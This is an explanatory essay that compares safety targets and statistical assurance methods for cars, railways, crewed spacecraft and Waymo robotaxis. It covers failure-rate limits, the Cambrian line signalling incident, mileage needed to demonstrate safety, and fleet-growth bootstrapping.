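ISO also permits some designs that would break aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures. A car's design may allow a single hardware fault to violate even an ASIL D safety goal if the manufacturer shows that the fault is sufficiently improbable. One way to show this is through special measures, such as using a stronger part than necessary or running parts before installation to remove those that fail early.

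A car's short running time limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a fault doesn't trigger a warning to the driver, ISO has engineers assume that it could last for the life of the vehicle. A car that runs 300 hours a year for 15 years runs for 4,500 hours in total, compared with perhaps 100,000 for an airliner. A backup that fails at a rate of 10^-6 per hour and is never checked will be unavailable for an average of 0.2% of the car's life. If a warning lamp leads to a repair within 20 hours of driving, the figure falls to 0.002%.

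The target covers only random hardware failures. As in aviation, there is no numerical limit for software faults, so a software fault that every car shares would add to the 300 events a year.

### Whether 300 failures a year are tolerable

A car accident usually kills far fewer people than an airliner crash. In 2016, the United States had 34,439 fatal car crashes and 37,461 deaths, or about 1.09 deaths per crash, according to *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). If each of the 300 car failures a year in the example caused a fatal crash, they would kill about 330 people a year. An airliner failure condition that occurred 0.03 times a year and killed 150 people each time would cause an average of 4.5 deaths a year. The car failures would therefore be 10,000 times as frequent as the airliner condition but would cause only about 70 times as many deaths.

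Many faults in car electronics lead only to a repair bill. Munir (2017) notes that Volkswagen Group builds more than 8 million vehicles a year with over 40 billion semiconductor devices, so a failure rate of one device in ten million would mean 4,000 failed vehicles a year. But the 10^-8 target covers only violations of a safety goal, and ASIL D goals concern hazards that can kill and are hard for drivers to control.

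This weakens the argument that drivers will cope with most failures. Engineers have already assigned lower levels to hazards that drivers can handle, so it would be a mistake to assume they can handle most of those left at level D. ISO's ratings also assume a driver who is alert, trained and obeying the law.

Suppose that half of the 300 failures happen in a dangerous situation, that the driver avoids harm in half of those, and that one in five of the other 75 is fatal. There would then be 15 fatal crashes and about 16 deaths a year, more than three times the airliner figure.

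Sixteen deaths would be hard to notice among existing road deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles and assume an average speed of 30 mph. On those figures, the illustrative fleet would have more than 9,000 fatal accidents a year. Even if all 300 failures were fatal, they would add only about 3% to that number. But a car has many critical functions, and if 30 of them failed at the limit and every failure killed somebody, the number of fatal accidents would double.

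ISO doesn't claim that such a result would be acceptable. It says the targets have no "absolute significance" and are useful for comparing new designs with existing ones. It considers a risk sufficiently low if it is comparable to that of systems "already in use and known to be safe". Manufacturers often use failure rates from engineering handbooks to show that they meet the targets. ISO considers these rates conservative, so real hardware should fail less often than the calculations predict.

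Fleet size therefore affects the car target only indirectly, through what people have come to accept from the cars already on the road. The 10^-8 target seems defensible as a limit on the risk to one driver, but it isn't enough to keep deaths low across the whole fleet. That depends on real failure rates well below the target, and on manufacturers recalling cars when a defect appears.

Lohn points out that some systems will move to a higher ASIL as automation leaves human drivers less able to intervene. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C2 is at level C, and removing the driver could raise it to level D, where the target is ten times stricter. A hazard already at level D can't move any higher, although it too would become more dangerous without a driver.

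### Trains and the safe stopped state

Rail engineers use a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a function may fail dangerously. Under EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, this rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers rates between 10^-6 and 10^-5 per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers rates between 10^-9 and 10^-8. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts the top level for aviation software in the same band as SIL 4, and ASIL D, the top level for cars, in the same band as SIL 3.

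Such comparisons are approximate. Lohn puts both ASIL D and SIL 4, the top level of the general industrial standard IEC 61508, at 10^-8, whereas the 2022 paper puts ASIL D a level below SIL 4.

The EU's common safety method for railways bases its failure-rate limits on the size of the accident. If the failure of a technical system could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the railway need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens no more than 10^-9 times per operating hour. For an accident that would typically affect very few people, the limit is 10^-7. ISO's severity ratings for cars put a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills a coach full of people in the same class, S3. Like the car target, the rail limits don't depend on how many vehicles have the system.

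It is easier to meet strict limits on a railway because a train can usually stop safely. Bloomfield and Rushby use a failed train that comes to a halt as their example of a safe failure. If equipment fails at rate λ and a proportion s of its failures stop the train, the rate of dangerous failures is

λ × (1 − s)

A train computer that fails once in 10,000 hours is poor by aviation standards, but if 99.99% of its failures stop the train, its dangerous failure rate is 10^-8 per hour. A fleet of 1,000 such trains, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have about 400 unplanned stops a year but a dangerous failure only about once in 25 years.

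Stopping a train has its own risks, for example if passengers climb down onto the track, but these are usually much smaller than the risk of a collision. An airliner in flight can't stop to reach safety. Cars are in between, because a stationary car may be safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. If a car can't reach a safe state quickly enough, ISO requires the manufacturer to specify how the car will operate until it does.

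### The Cambrian line: one failure, four trains

A safe stopped state helps only if the equipment detects the failure, and the equipment on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales did not. Since 2011 the line has used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, in which central computers send instructions by radio, including temporary speed restrictions, and a display in the cab shows drivers how fast they may go.

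The signalling computers restarted automatically on 19 October 2017, at about 23:04 according to *Investigating Software Failures*, a presentation on the incident. The restriction data did not upload, but a screen wrongly showed that it had, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a summary by Network Rail, which runs the track.

The next morning, four trains travelled over the line without the restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The limit was there to give people using the crossing enough warning. If they would have 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, they would have only 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but RAIB's chief inspector called the events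 potentially dangerous.

The trains kept moving because a missing restriction looked the same from the cab as no restriction. A system could guard against this by refusing to authorise any movement until it had confirmed that the full list of restrictions was loaded, so a failure to load the list would delay trains instead of endangering them.

The Cambrian incident also shows that the effect of fleet size on risk can depend on whether trains share a system. If each train carries its own copy and the copies fail independently, doubling the number of trains doubles the expected number of failures. If all the trains depend on one central computer, doubling their number leaves its failure rate unchanged, but each failure affects twice as many trains. With ten times the traffic, the same missed upload would have left 40 trains without restrictions.

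A target in failures per hour may not reflect this difference. If a central computer runs all year with a dangerous failure rate of 10^-8 per hour, the chance of a dangerous failure that year is about 1 in 11,000, whether it controls four trains or 400. The EU's stricter limit for accidents that kill many people accounts for some of the difference, but that limit is the same for any number of trains.

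Exposure to this fault may also be better measured in restarts than in hours of running, because the data disappeared during a restart. If one restart in 10,000 loses the data, a computer that restarts every night will lose it about once in 27 years, and one that restarts once a month about once in 830 years. A restart caused the failure on the Cambrian line, whereas regular restarts were the remedy for the Boeing 787's counter.

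Because the installation was a pilot, the industry could learn from it before extending the technology to other lines, but it learned slowly. In a follow-up letter, Stewart (2024), of Britain's rail regulator, recorded two of the investigators' recommendations as closed in March 2024, more than four years after their report came out.

### Crewed spacecraft: high individual risk, low fleet risk

NASA's safety requirements for crewed spacecraft limit the probability of losing the crew in one mission. For the commercial spacecraft that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, the limit is 1 in 270 for a mission of about 210 days. For Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, it is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission.

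These risks are very high for an individual astronaut. An airline that made 1,000 flights a day with a 1 in 270 chance of disaster on each would lose three or four aircraft every day. The difference looks smaller when the risk is averaged over a mission's 5,040 hours, which gives about 7 × 10^-7 per hour, only seven times the FAA's guideline for individual risk from an airliner defect. But that average understates the danger during launch and re-entry, which take up a tiny part of the mission.

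Fleet risk stays low because so few missions fly. The table shows the chance of losing at least one crew if every mission is exactly at its risk limit.

| Missions | Space station, 1 in 270 each | Artemis, 1 in 30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 29% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 49% |

With two flights a year to the space station, NASA would expect to lose a crew about once in 135 years. A company that flew tourists every day at the same risk per flight would lose a crew about every nine months. A busy commercial service would therefore need a stricter safety requirement than a small government programme, even if each passenger were as willing as an astronaut to take the risk.

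Astronauts are also a small group of trained volunteers who know the danger, whereas a railway exposes many passengers and people at level crossings who never agreed to any particular risk. This difference justifies a higher individual risk for astronauts, but losing a crew is still serious. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986 and Columbia during re-entry in 2003, killing seven astronauts each time. NASA stopped Shuttle flights for more than two years after each accident.

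A lander on the Moon also has no equivalent of a train's safe stop. NASA's inspector general found that the agency couldn't rescue an Artemis crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. A failure that only stops the lander from taking off could therefore be fatal.

### Why so few flights verify so little

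Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, an observed rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk was the same on every flight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 550. Even a spacecraft that exactly met the 1 in 270 requirement would have a 9% chance of two or more losses in 135 flights. NASA also changed the Shuttle after each accident, so the flights didn't all test the same design.

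A record without losses can be more misleading. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, after 24 successes. The table shows the highest risk per flight consistent with an unbroken run of successes, at two confidence levels.

| Flights without a loss | 50% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 4 |
| 24 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 34 |
| 808 | 1 in 1,166 | 1 in 270 |

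It would take 808 successful flights in a row, or about 400 years at two flights a year, to show with 95% confidence that a spacecraft meets the 1 in 270 requirement. The looser Artemis limit of 1 in 30 would still take 89 flights. Checking a limit of 10^-8 per hour takes 300 million failure-free hours, but a fleet of 100 million cars drives that many hours in less than four days.

NASA has to rely mostly on analysis and ground tests instead. It can estimate how often each part of a spacecraft might fail and combine the estimates, as aircraft manufacturers do. The limit of 1 in 270 is far less demanding than 10^-9, so moderate errors in these estimates matter less than they would for an airliner. But the combined estimate can still be wrong if the analysts overlook a way for the spacecraft to fail, and at two flights a year the mistake may go unnoticed for decades.

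Each test flight is therefore valuable, especially if it closely resembles the real mission. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the inspector general criticised NASA for not following the "test like you fly" principle in the uncrewed demonstrations of its lunar landers. NASA can't make up for this by flying many times. It expects to spend over $18 billion on the landers through fiscal year 2030, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, and has planned two crewed landings for 2028.

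In February 2026, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing. One more success would hardly change the statistical estimate, but the flight could expose a serious fault. If the test flight exercises the same equipment in the same conditions as a mission, a fault that would ruin one mission in three has a one in three chance of appearing. A fault that would ruin one mission in 100 would probably remain hidden, although it would account for nearly a third of the risk that NASA allows for an Artemis mission.

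## Robotaxis: what accumulated miles can prove

Spacecraft fly too rarely for their record to show whether they meet their safety targets, but robotaxis, which are driverless cars for hire, can build up a record quickly. Waymo's robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week in American cities. At that pace, it takes only months to find out whether they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Deaths are so much rarer than injuries that even hundreds of millions of miles leave doubt about whether the cars kill fewer people.

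### How safe a robotaxi should be

The usual starting point is the average human driver. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. Many engineers want self-driving cars to do much better, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites proposals to make them 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation.

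To compare these targets, we need an average speed. At 30 mph, a car takes 33 million hours to drive a billion miles, so one death per billion miles is 3 × 10^-8 per hour. The table converts each target at that speed. Its last column gives the yearly deaths if robotaxis exactly met the target and did all US driving, about 3.2 trillion miles a year.

| Target | Deaths per mile | Deaths per hour at 30 mph | US deaths per year |
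|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.09 × 10^-8 | 3.3 × 10^-7 | 35,000 |
| EU indicative figure | 3.3 × 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 11,000 |
| 10 times safer than average | 1.09 × 10^-9 | 3.3 × 10^-8 | 3,500 |
| 100 times safer | 1.09 × 10^-10 | 3.3 × 10^-9 | 350 |
| 1,000 times safer | 1.09 × 10^-11 | 3.3 × 10^-10 | 35 |

Whether a limit is set per hour or per mile matters in slow city traffic. A limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour allows twice as many deaths per mile at 15 mph as at 30 mph.

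There is a good argument for a modest safety target. Waymo cites a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument for a strict target is based on the total risk across the fleet. If robotaxis did all the driving and were only as safe as human drivers, people would blame the companies that wrote the software for 35,000 deaths a year.

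### What miles alone can show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), at RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If a car causes deaths at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human average, the test must be long enough that a car at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That gives

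n = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover that distance in about 16 months. It would need 13 years without a death to show that its cars are ten times safer than average, and more than 130 years to show that they are 100 times safer.

A safe car can also fail this test. A car ten times safer than average has a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and after one death the same method requires 435 million miles in total. RAND also estimated that demonstrating a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, during which around 43 people would die.

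These numbers limit what driving alone can show. Their "95% confidence" is meant in the classical sense, which describes how often an unsafe car would pass the test. It is not the probability that a particular car is safe, which depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

### What prior confidence changes

Zhao and colleagues brought in that earlier knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior belief that fits what the assessor can justify. Suppose that the assessor has confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal of ε deaths per mile. The claim to be shown is that the rate is no higher than p. For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts the good car exactly at ε and the bad car just above p, where the two are hardest to tell apart. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, then takes

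n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set ε at one-hundredth of the average human driver's fatality rate and p at the human average. An assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs 69 million death-free miles, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, and one with about 50% needs roughly as many as RAND calculated.

The assessor needs fewer miles only because of the earlier belief. Someone who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs little more evidence to conclude that it is at least as safe, and someone who is 95% sure needs no miles at all. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to expect anything better.

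With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula. A car that meets the goal might be far safer than the goal requires, and they allow death rates as low as 10^-15 per mile, a floor set by unavoidable hardware failures. A car that safe would almost never kill anybody, so a death is strong evidence that the assessor was wrong about it. Raising the floor to 10^-12 would reduce the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles.

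In RAND's example of a car 20% safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles after 43 deaths, while the other methods require between 5 and 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues describe this as 10 to 20 times more driving. They argue that it is in the interest of public safety because the other methods contain optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified.

### Why learned software earns less confidence in advance

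Prior confidence in an airliner's software comes from tracing every requirement through the specification to the code. A robotaxi recognises pedestrians and predicts traffic with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from a large set of examples. Nobody writes down all the ways a pedestrian can look, so engineers have no complete requirement to check the software against, and they can't tell how it reaches its decisions by inspecting the trained software.

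Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that avoiding faults can't be the main safety strategy for such systems, because it isn't currently feasible to understand well enough how they work. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise say that machine learning rules out most established ways to gain assurance. An assessor therefore can't claim 90% confidence just because the developers followed a careful process, even though aviation regulators in effect do.

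The alternative is to pair the learned software with a simpler backup system that detects danger and can stop the car. Engineers can check this backup by conventional methods. The example with 69 million miles assumes such a backup. However, the backup must locate other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out is difficult without machine learning.

Stopping a robotaxi isn't always safe. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). It stopped in the right lane on a stretch with no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

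Another possible source of confidence is the trend in how often the human driver on board takes over during testing. Zhao and colleagues studied 528 takeovers in Waymo test cars over 51 months. By the end of that period, their models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. They considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims. A software update could make the cars much more dangerous, and the forecast wouldn't change until something went wrong.

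How to justify enough prior confidence for the safety levels people want from robotaxis was still described as "an unsolved problem". Assurance therefore depends more on the operating record than it does in aviation.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from those figures. The 95% intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

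| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The robotaxis also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

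Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

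The serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo confirms these from police reports, and records a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Figures for individual cities can be weaker still. Over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. That is a 100% reduction, but average human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. In Los Angeles, Waymo again had none, while human drivers would have had about ten. Their chance of having none there is about 1 in 20,000.

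The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes, the latter very close to Waymo's own figure.

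The results by city agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of crash and different periods, and Waymo adjusts its human crash rate for neighbourhood. But they differ enough that it is unwise to quote one percentage as Waymo's safety advantage.

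Crash reports also suggest why the cars do well. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

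### Objections to the comparison

An average of all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. A sober person deciding whether to drive or take a robotaxi would want a stricter benchmark. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive, which makes it hard to calculate a rate for everyone else.

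Insurance data answer part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The study has no separate comparison with sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

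Critics can also object to where and when the cars were driven. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles, and doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow, so we can't infer from the record how the same cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, to match the police data on human drivers. The US 101 crash therefore wouldn't count even if it had happened on a city street. The rule treats both sides equally, but it could make a car look safer than it is if the car's typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place and leave others to swerve around it.

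Waymo's cars also sometimes drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt and probably has some effect on the injury figures. The airbag figures show the same 82% reduction, and empty cars can't explain that because airbags fire whether or not anybody is inside.

The objection about software versions is harder to dismiss. Waymo adds up miles driven by many versions, but a passenger rides in only the latest. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part. The most recent miles offer some reassurance. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million, more than a third of its new total, in the first half of 2026. Its reduction in injury crashes was 82% both before and after those miles were added, so they must have been about as good as the rest.

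A large rise in injuries should also show up soon. Over the 4 million miles Waymo drives each week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo has about three, so a version as bad as the average driver would stand out within a week or two. But at the national rate, the fleet would have one death every 23 weeks, so a version that made deaths several times more likely could be in use for months before anybody noticed, unless it also caused more injuries.

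### Why the record says less about deaths

Waymo passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles in July 2026, but this doesn't settle whether its cars have as low a fatality rate as human drivers. RAND's calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crash rates.

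Its three crashes with serious injuries or worse would include any fatal ones, so if the police reports are complete, between zero and three of the crashes it counts were fatal. The table shows the highest death rate consistent with each possible number of fatal crashes at 95% confidence, assuming one death per fatal crash.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US average |
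|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.6 |

In none of these cases do the miles alone show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than average.

The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road. When two human drivers collide, the miles of both count, but when a Waymo collides with a human driver, only the Waymo's miles do. A fairer benchmark would count each vehicle involved in a fatal crash. American crashes of all kinds involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that held for fatal ones, the human figure would rise from 1.09 to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, and a record with no deaths would be clearly better than average. But the national figure includes freeways and country roads, and the right figure for city streets could be lower.

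A 95% drop in serious injuries doesn't establish that deaths fell by as much. If they did, Waymo's cars would have about one-twentieth the death rate of human drivers. There is reason to expect a large reduction, because the cars keep to the speed limit and alcohol can't impair their driving. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

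But humans caused these crashes, so they can't include any kind that only a machine would cause. The software fault in the 737 MAX killed people without first causing a run of minor injuries, and a rare fault in a robotaxi might do the same. Confirming a twentyfold improvement from miles alone would take over 5 billion miles without a death.

A single crash can still change the results. On 16 November 2026, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others hurt, according to *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026), which was published while police were still investigating. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so if both cars were driverless and the police classify the injury as serious, this crash would add two to a total that stood at three in June. The statistical intervals above also assume that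 crashes are independent, an assumption that becomes less accurate as more of the cars on the road run the same software.

### What a record without detail can hide

So far, the calculations have treated all failures of a given severity as the same. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, asked what happens if the record leaves out the type of failure. They considered a safety monitor that either allows each manoeuvre a car plans or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A detailed log records which of these mistakes the monitor made, while a coarse log records only that it failed.

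If the monitor never fails, the detail missing from one log makes no difference. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the engineering goal has been met needs the same number of correct decisions with either log to reach 95% confidence.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor would need after a single failure to restore the assessor's confidence. If it had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing, it needed roughly 10 billion more with the coarse log. With the detailed log, it needed about 10 trillion more, provided the assessor could rule out the possibility that either type of mistake was vanishingly rare. If the assessor couldn't rule that out, no number of further correct decisions was enough.

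The reason is similar to the effect of a death on a strong prior. A pessimist might believe that a good monitor makes only needless interventions and never allows anything dangerous. One dangerous decision would prove that the monitor isn't good. With a coarse log, the assessor can't draw that conclusion because the failure might have been harmless, so an analysis meant to be cautious can end up far too optimistic.

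Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible mix of failure types and using the worst one. Their targets are illustrative, and they haven't linked a monitor's mistakes to crashes per mile, so their numbers don't apply directly to Waymo. The warning about pooled data seems to apply to Waymo, though, because a total for deaths or injuries can hide a kind of failure that a safe car should never have.

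They also tested the case where the assessor suspects that successive decisions aren't independent. In one example, confidence rose at first as the monitor kept succeeding, then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes had become better evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor. More miles on the same dry streets could have this effect for a robotaxi fleet, so records of weather, road type and software version matter as well as total distance.

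Public data on American robotaxis are often incomplete. NHTSA dropped the postcode from its crash reports in June 2025 and restored it that September. It doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo does so voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that files crash reports. It can show that a company has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not how often its cars crash.

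## Robotaxis: how fast a fleet can grow on its own record

Robotaxi companies add cars and cities long before they have driven the billions of miles needed to show how often their cars kill people. They start with a few cars and expand if no trouble appears. In 2022, Bishop and colleagues worked out how much expansion a clean record can justify. They replaced claims about a car's lifetime accident rate, which nobody can support before the cars are in wide use, with the more modest claim that the fleet will have no mishap in its next stretch of operation, such as the coming year. If the fleet has none, its longer record supports a claim about a longer stretch.

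They call this bootstrapping confidence. A mishap can be a fatal crash, any crash or a near miss, depending on what the assessor wants to predict. It counts only if the self-driving system caused it.

### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of further operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. The formula is

T_hor = k × T_past

T_past is the amount of operation completed without a mishap, measured for example in vehicle-months. The multiplier k depends on the chosen limit and on how confident the assessor was, before the cars began operating, that they had no fault capable of causing a mishap. Bishop and colleagues calculate k with conservative Bayesian inference.

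With 92% prior confidence and a 5% limit on the chance of a mishap, k is 5. If the number of vehicles stays constant, two months without a mishap support another ten months of operation, and five years support another 25, enough to cover the rest of a 30-year working life.

### Why growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose that a factory adds cars at a steady rate, starting from none. The size of the fleet is proportional to the time t since production began, and its total driving is proportional to t². The horizon ends when total driving reaches k + 1 times its present amount, which happens when the elapsed time reaches √(k + 1) times t. The time remaining is therefore

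t_hor = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k at 5, this is 1.45t, so one year without a mishap supports about 17 more months instead of five more years. The production rate cancels out, because building ten times as many cars produces evidence ten times as fast but also uses up the future driving supported by that evidence ten times as fast.

The table shows the horizon after one year for an assessor who wants a 95% chance of no mishap.

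| k | Prior confidence needed | Constant fleet | Steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 | 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 5 | 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 10 | 93% | 10 years | 28 months |
| 100 | 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

An assessor who wants to predict only a short way ahead can start with modest confidence. In the last row, the assessor needs about as much confidence before the first trip as after the year of driving, so that year adds almost nothing.

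A sudden increase in production also shortens the horizon. Bishop and colleagues simulate a fleet for a restricted site such as a mine, with k set to 5. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months, which gives 120 vehicle-months of driving and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for five vehicles. But at month 24 a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon falls to 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

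A limit on risk therefore limits growth. Before the next review, the fleet's total driving must not exceed k + 1 times the total so far, a limit of 720 vehicle-months in this example. With ten new vehicles a month, the fleet would reach that limit in ten months. If a regulator reviewed the record once a year, the factory could add just under seven vehicles a month.

If a fleet doubles every year, its total driving also doubles every year, so its horizon stays the same length. With k at 5, the horizon is the time the total takes to grow sixfold, which is about 2.6 years, or 1.3 years if the fleet doubles every six months.

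Nobody can be very confident that the learned software in cars on public roads has no faults, so Bishop and colleagues let the assessor claim a very low accident rate instead. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a test car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap, which makes k equal to 3. One car that drives for a month without a mishap justifies running three cars the next month and nine the month after. After those three months, the cars have completed 13 vehicle-months, enough for the nine to continue for another 4.3 months. This shortcut works only for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, over which a car at the claimed rate would have a 1% chance of an accident.

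A single mishap invalidates the argument. That is reasonable early on, because a car with a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres is unlikely to have one in its first 100,000. But a car that exactly meets that target still has a 10% chance of a serious accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues do not yet have a method for the period after the first mishap but before there are enough mishaps to use ordinary statistics.

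If any crash that the software causes counts as a mishap, Waymo has reached that period. In May 2026, one of its cars stopped for an officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer, and rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

### Who bears the risk of the first stage

On the first day of operation, T_past is zero, so the horizon is zero too. Only prior confidence can justify deploying the cars. If that confidence is 92%, the chance of an eventual mishap could be as high as 8%, which is above the 5% limit.

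Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects that bootstrapping exposes road users to undue risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk, he raises this objection both to arguments based on test driving alone and to those that start from a belief that the car is "probably perfect". He says releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" with no driver on board is unsafe.

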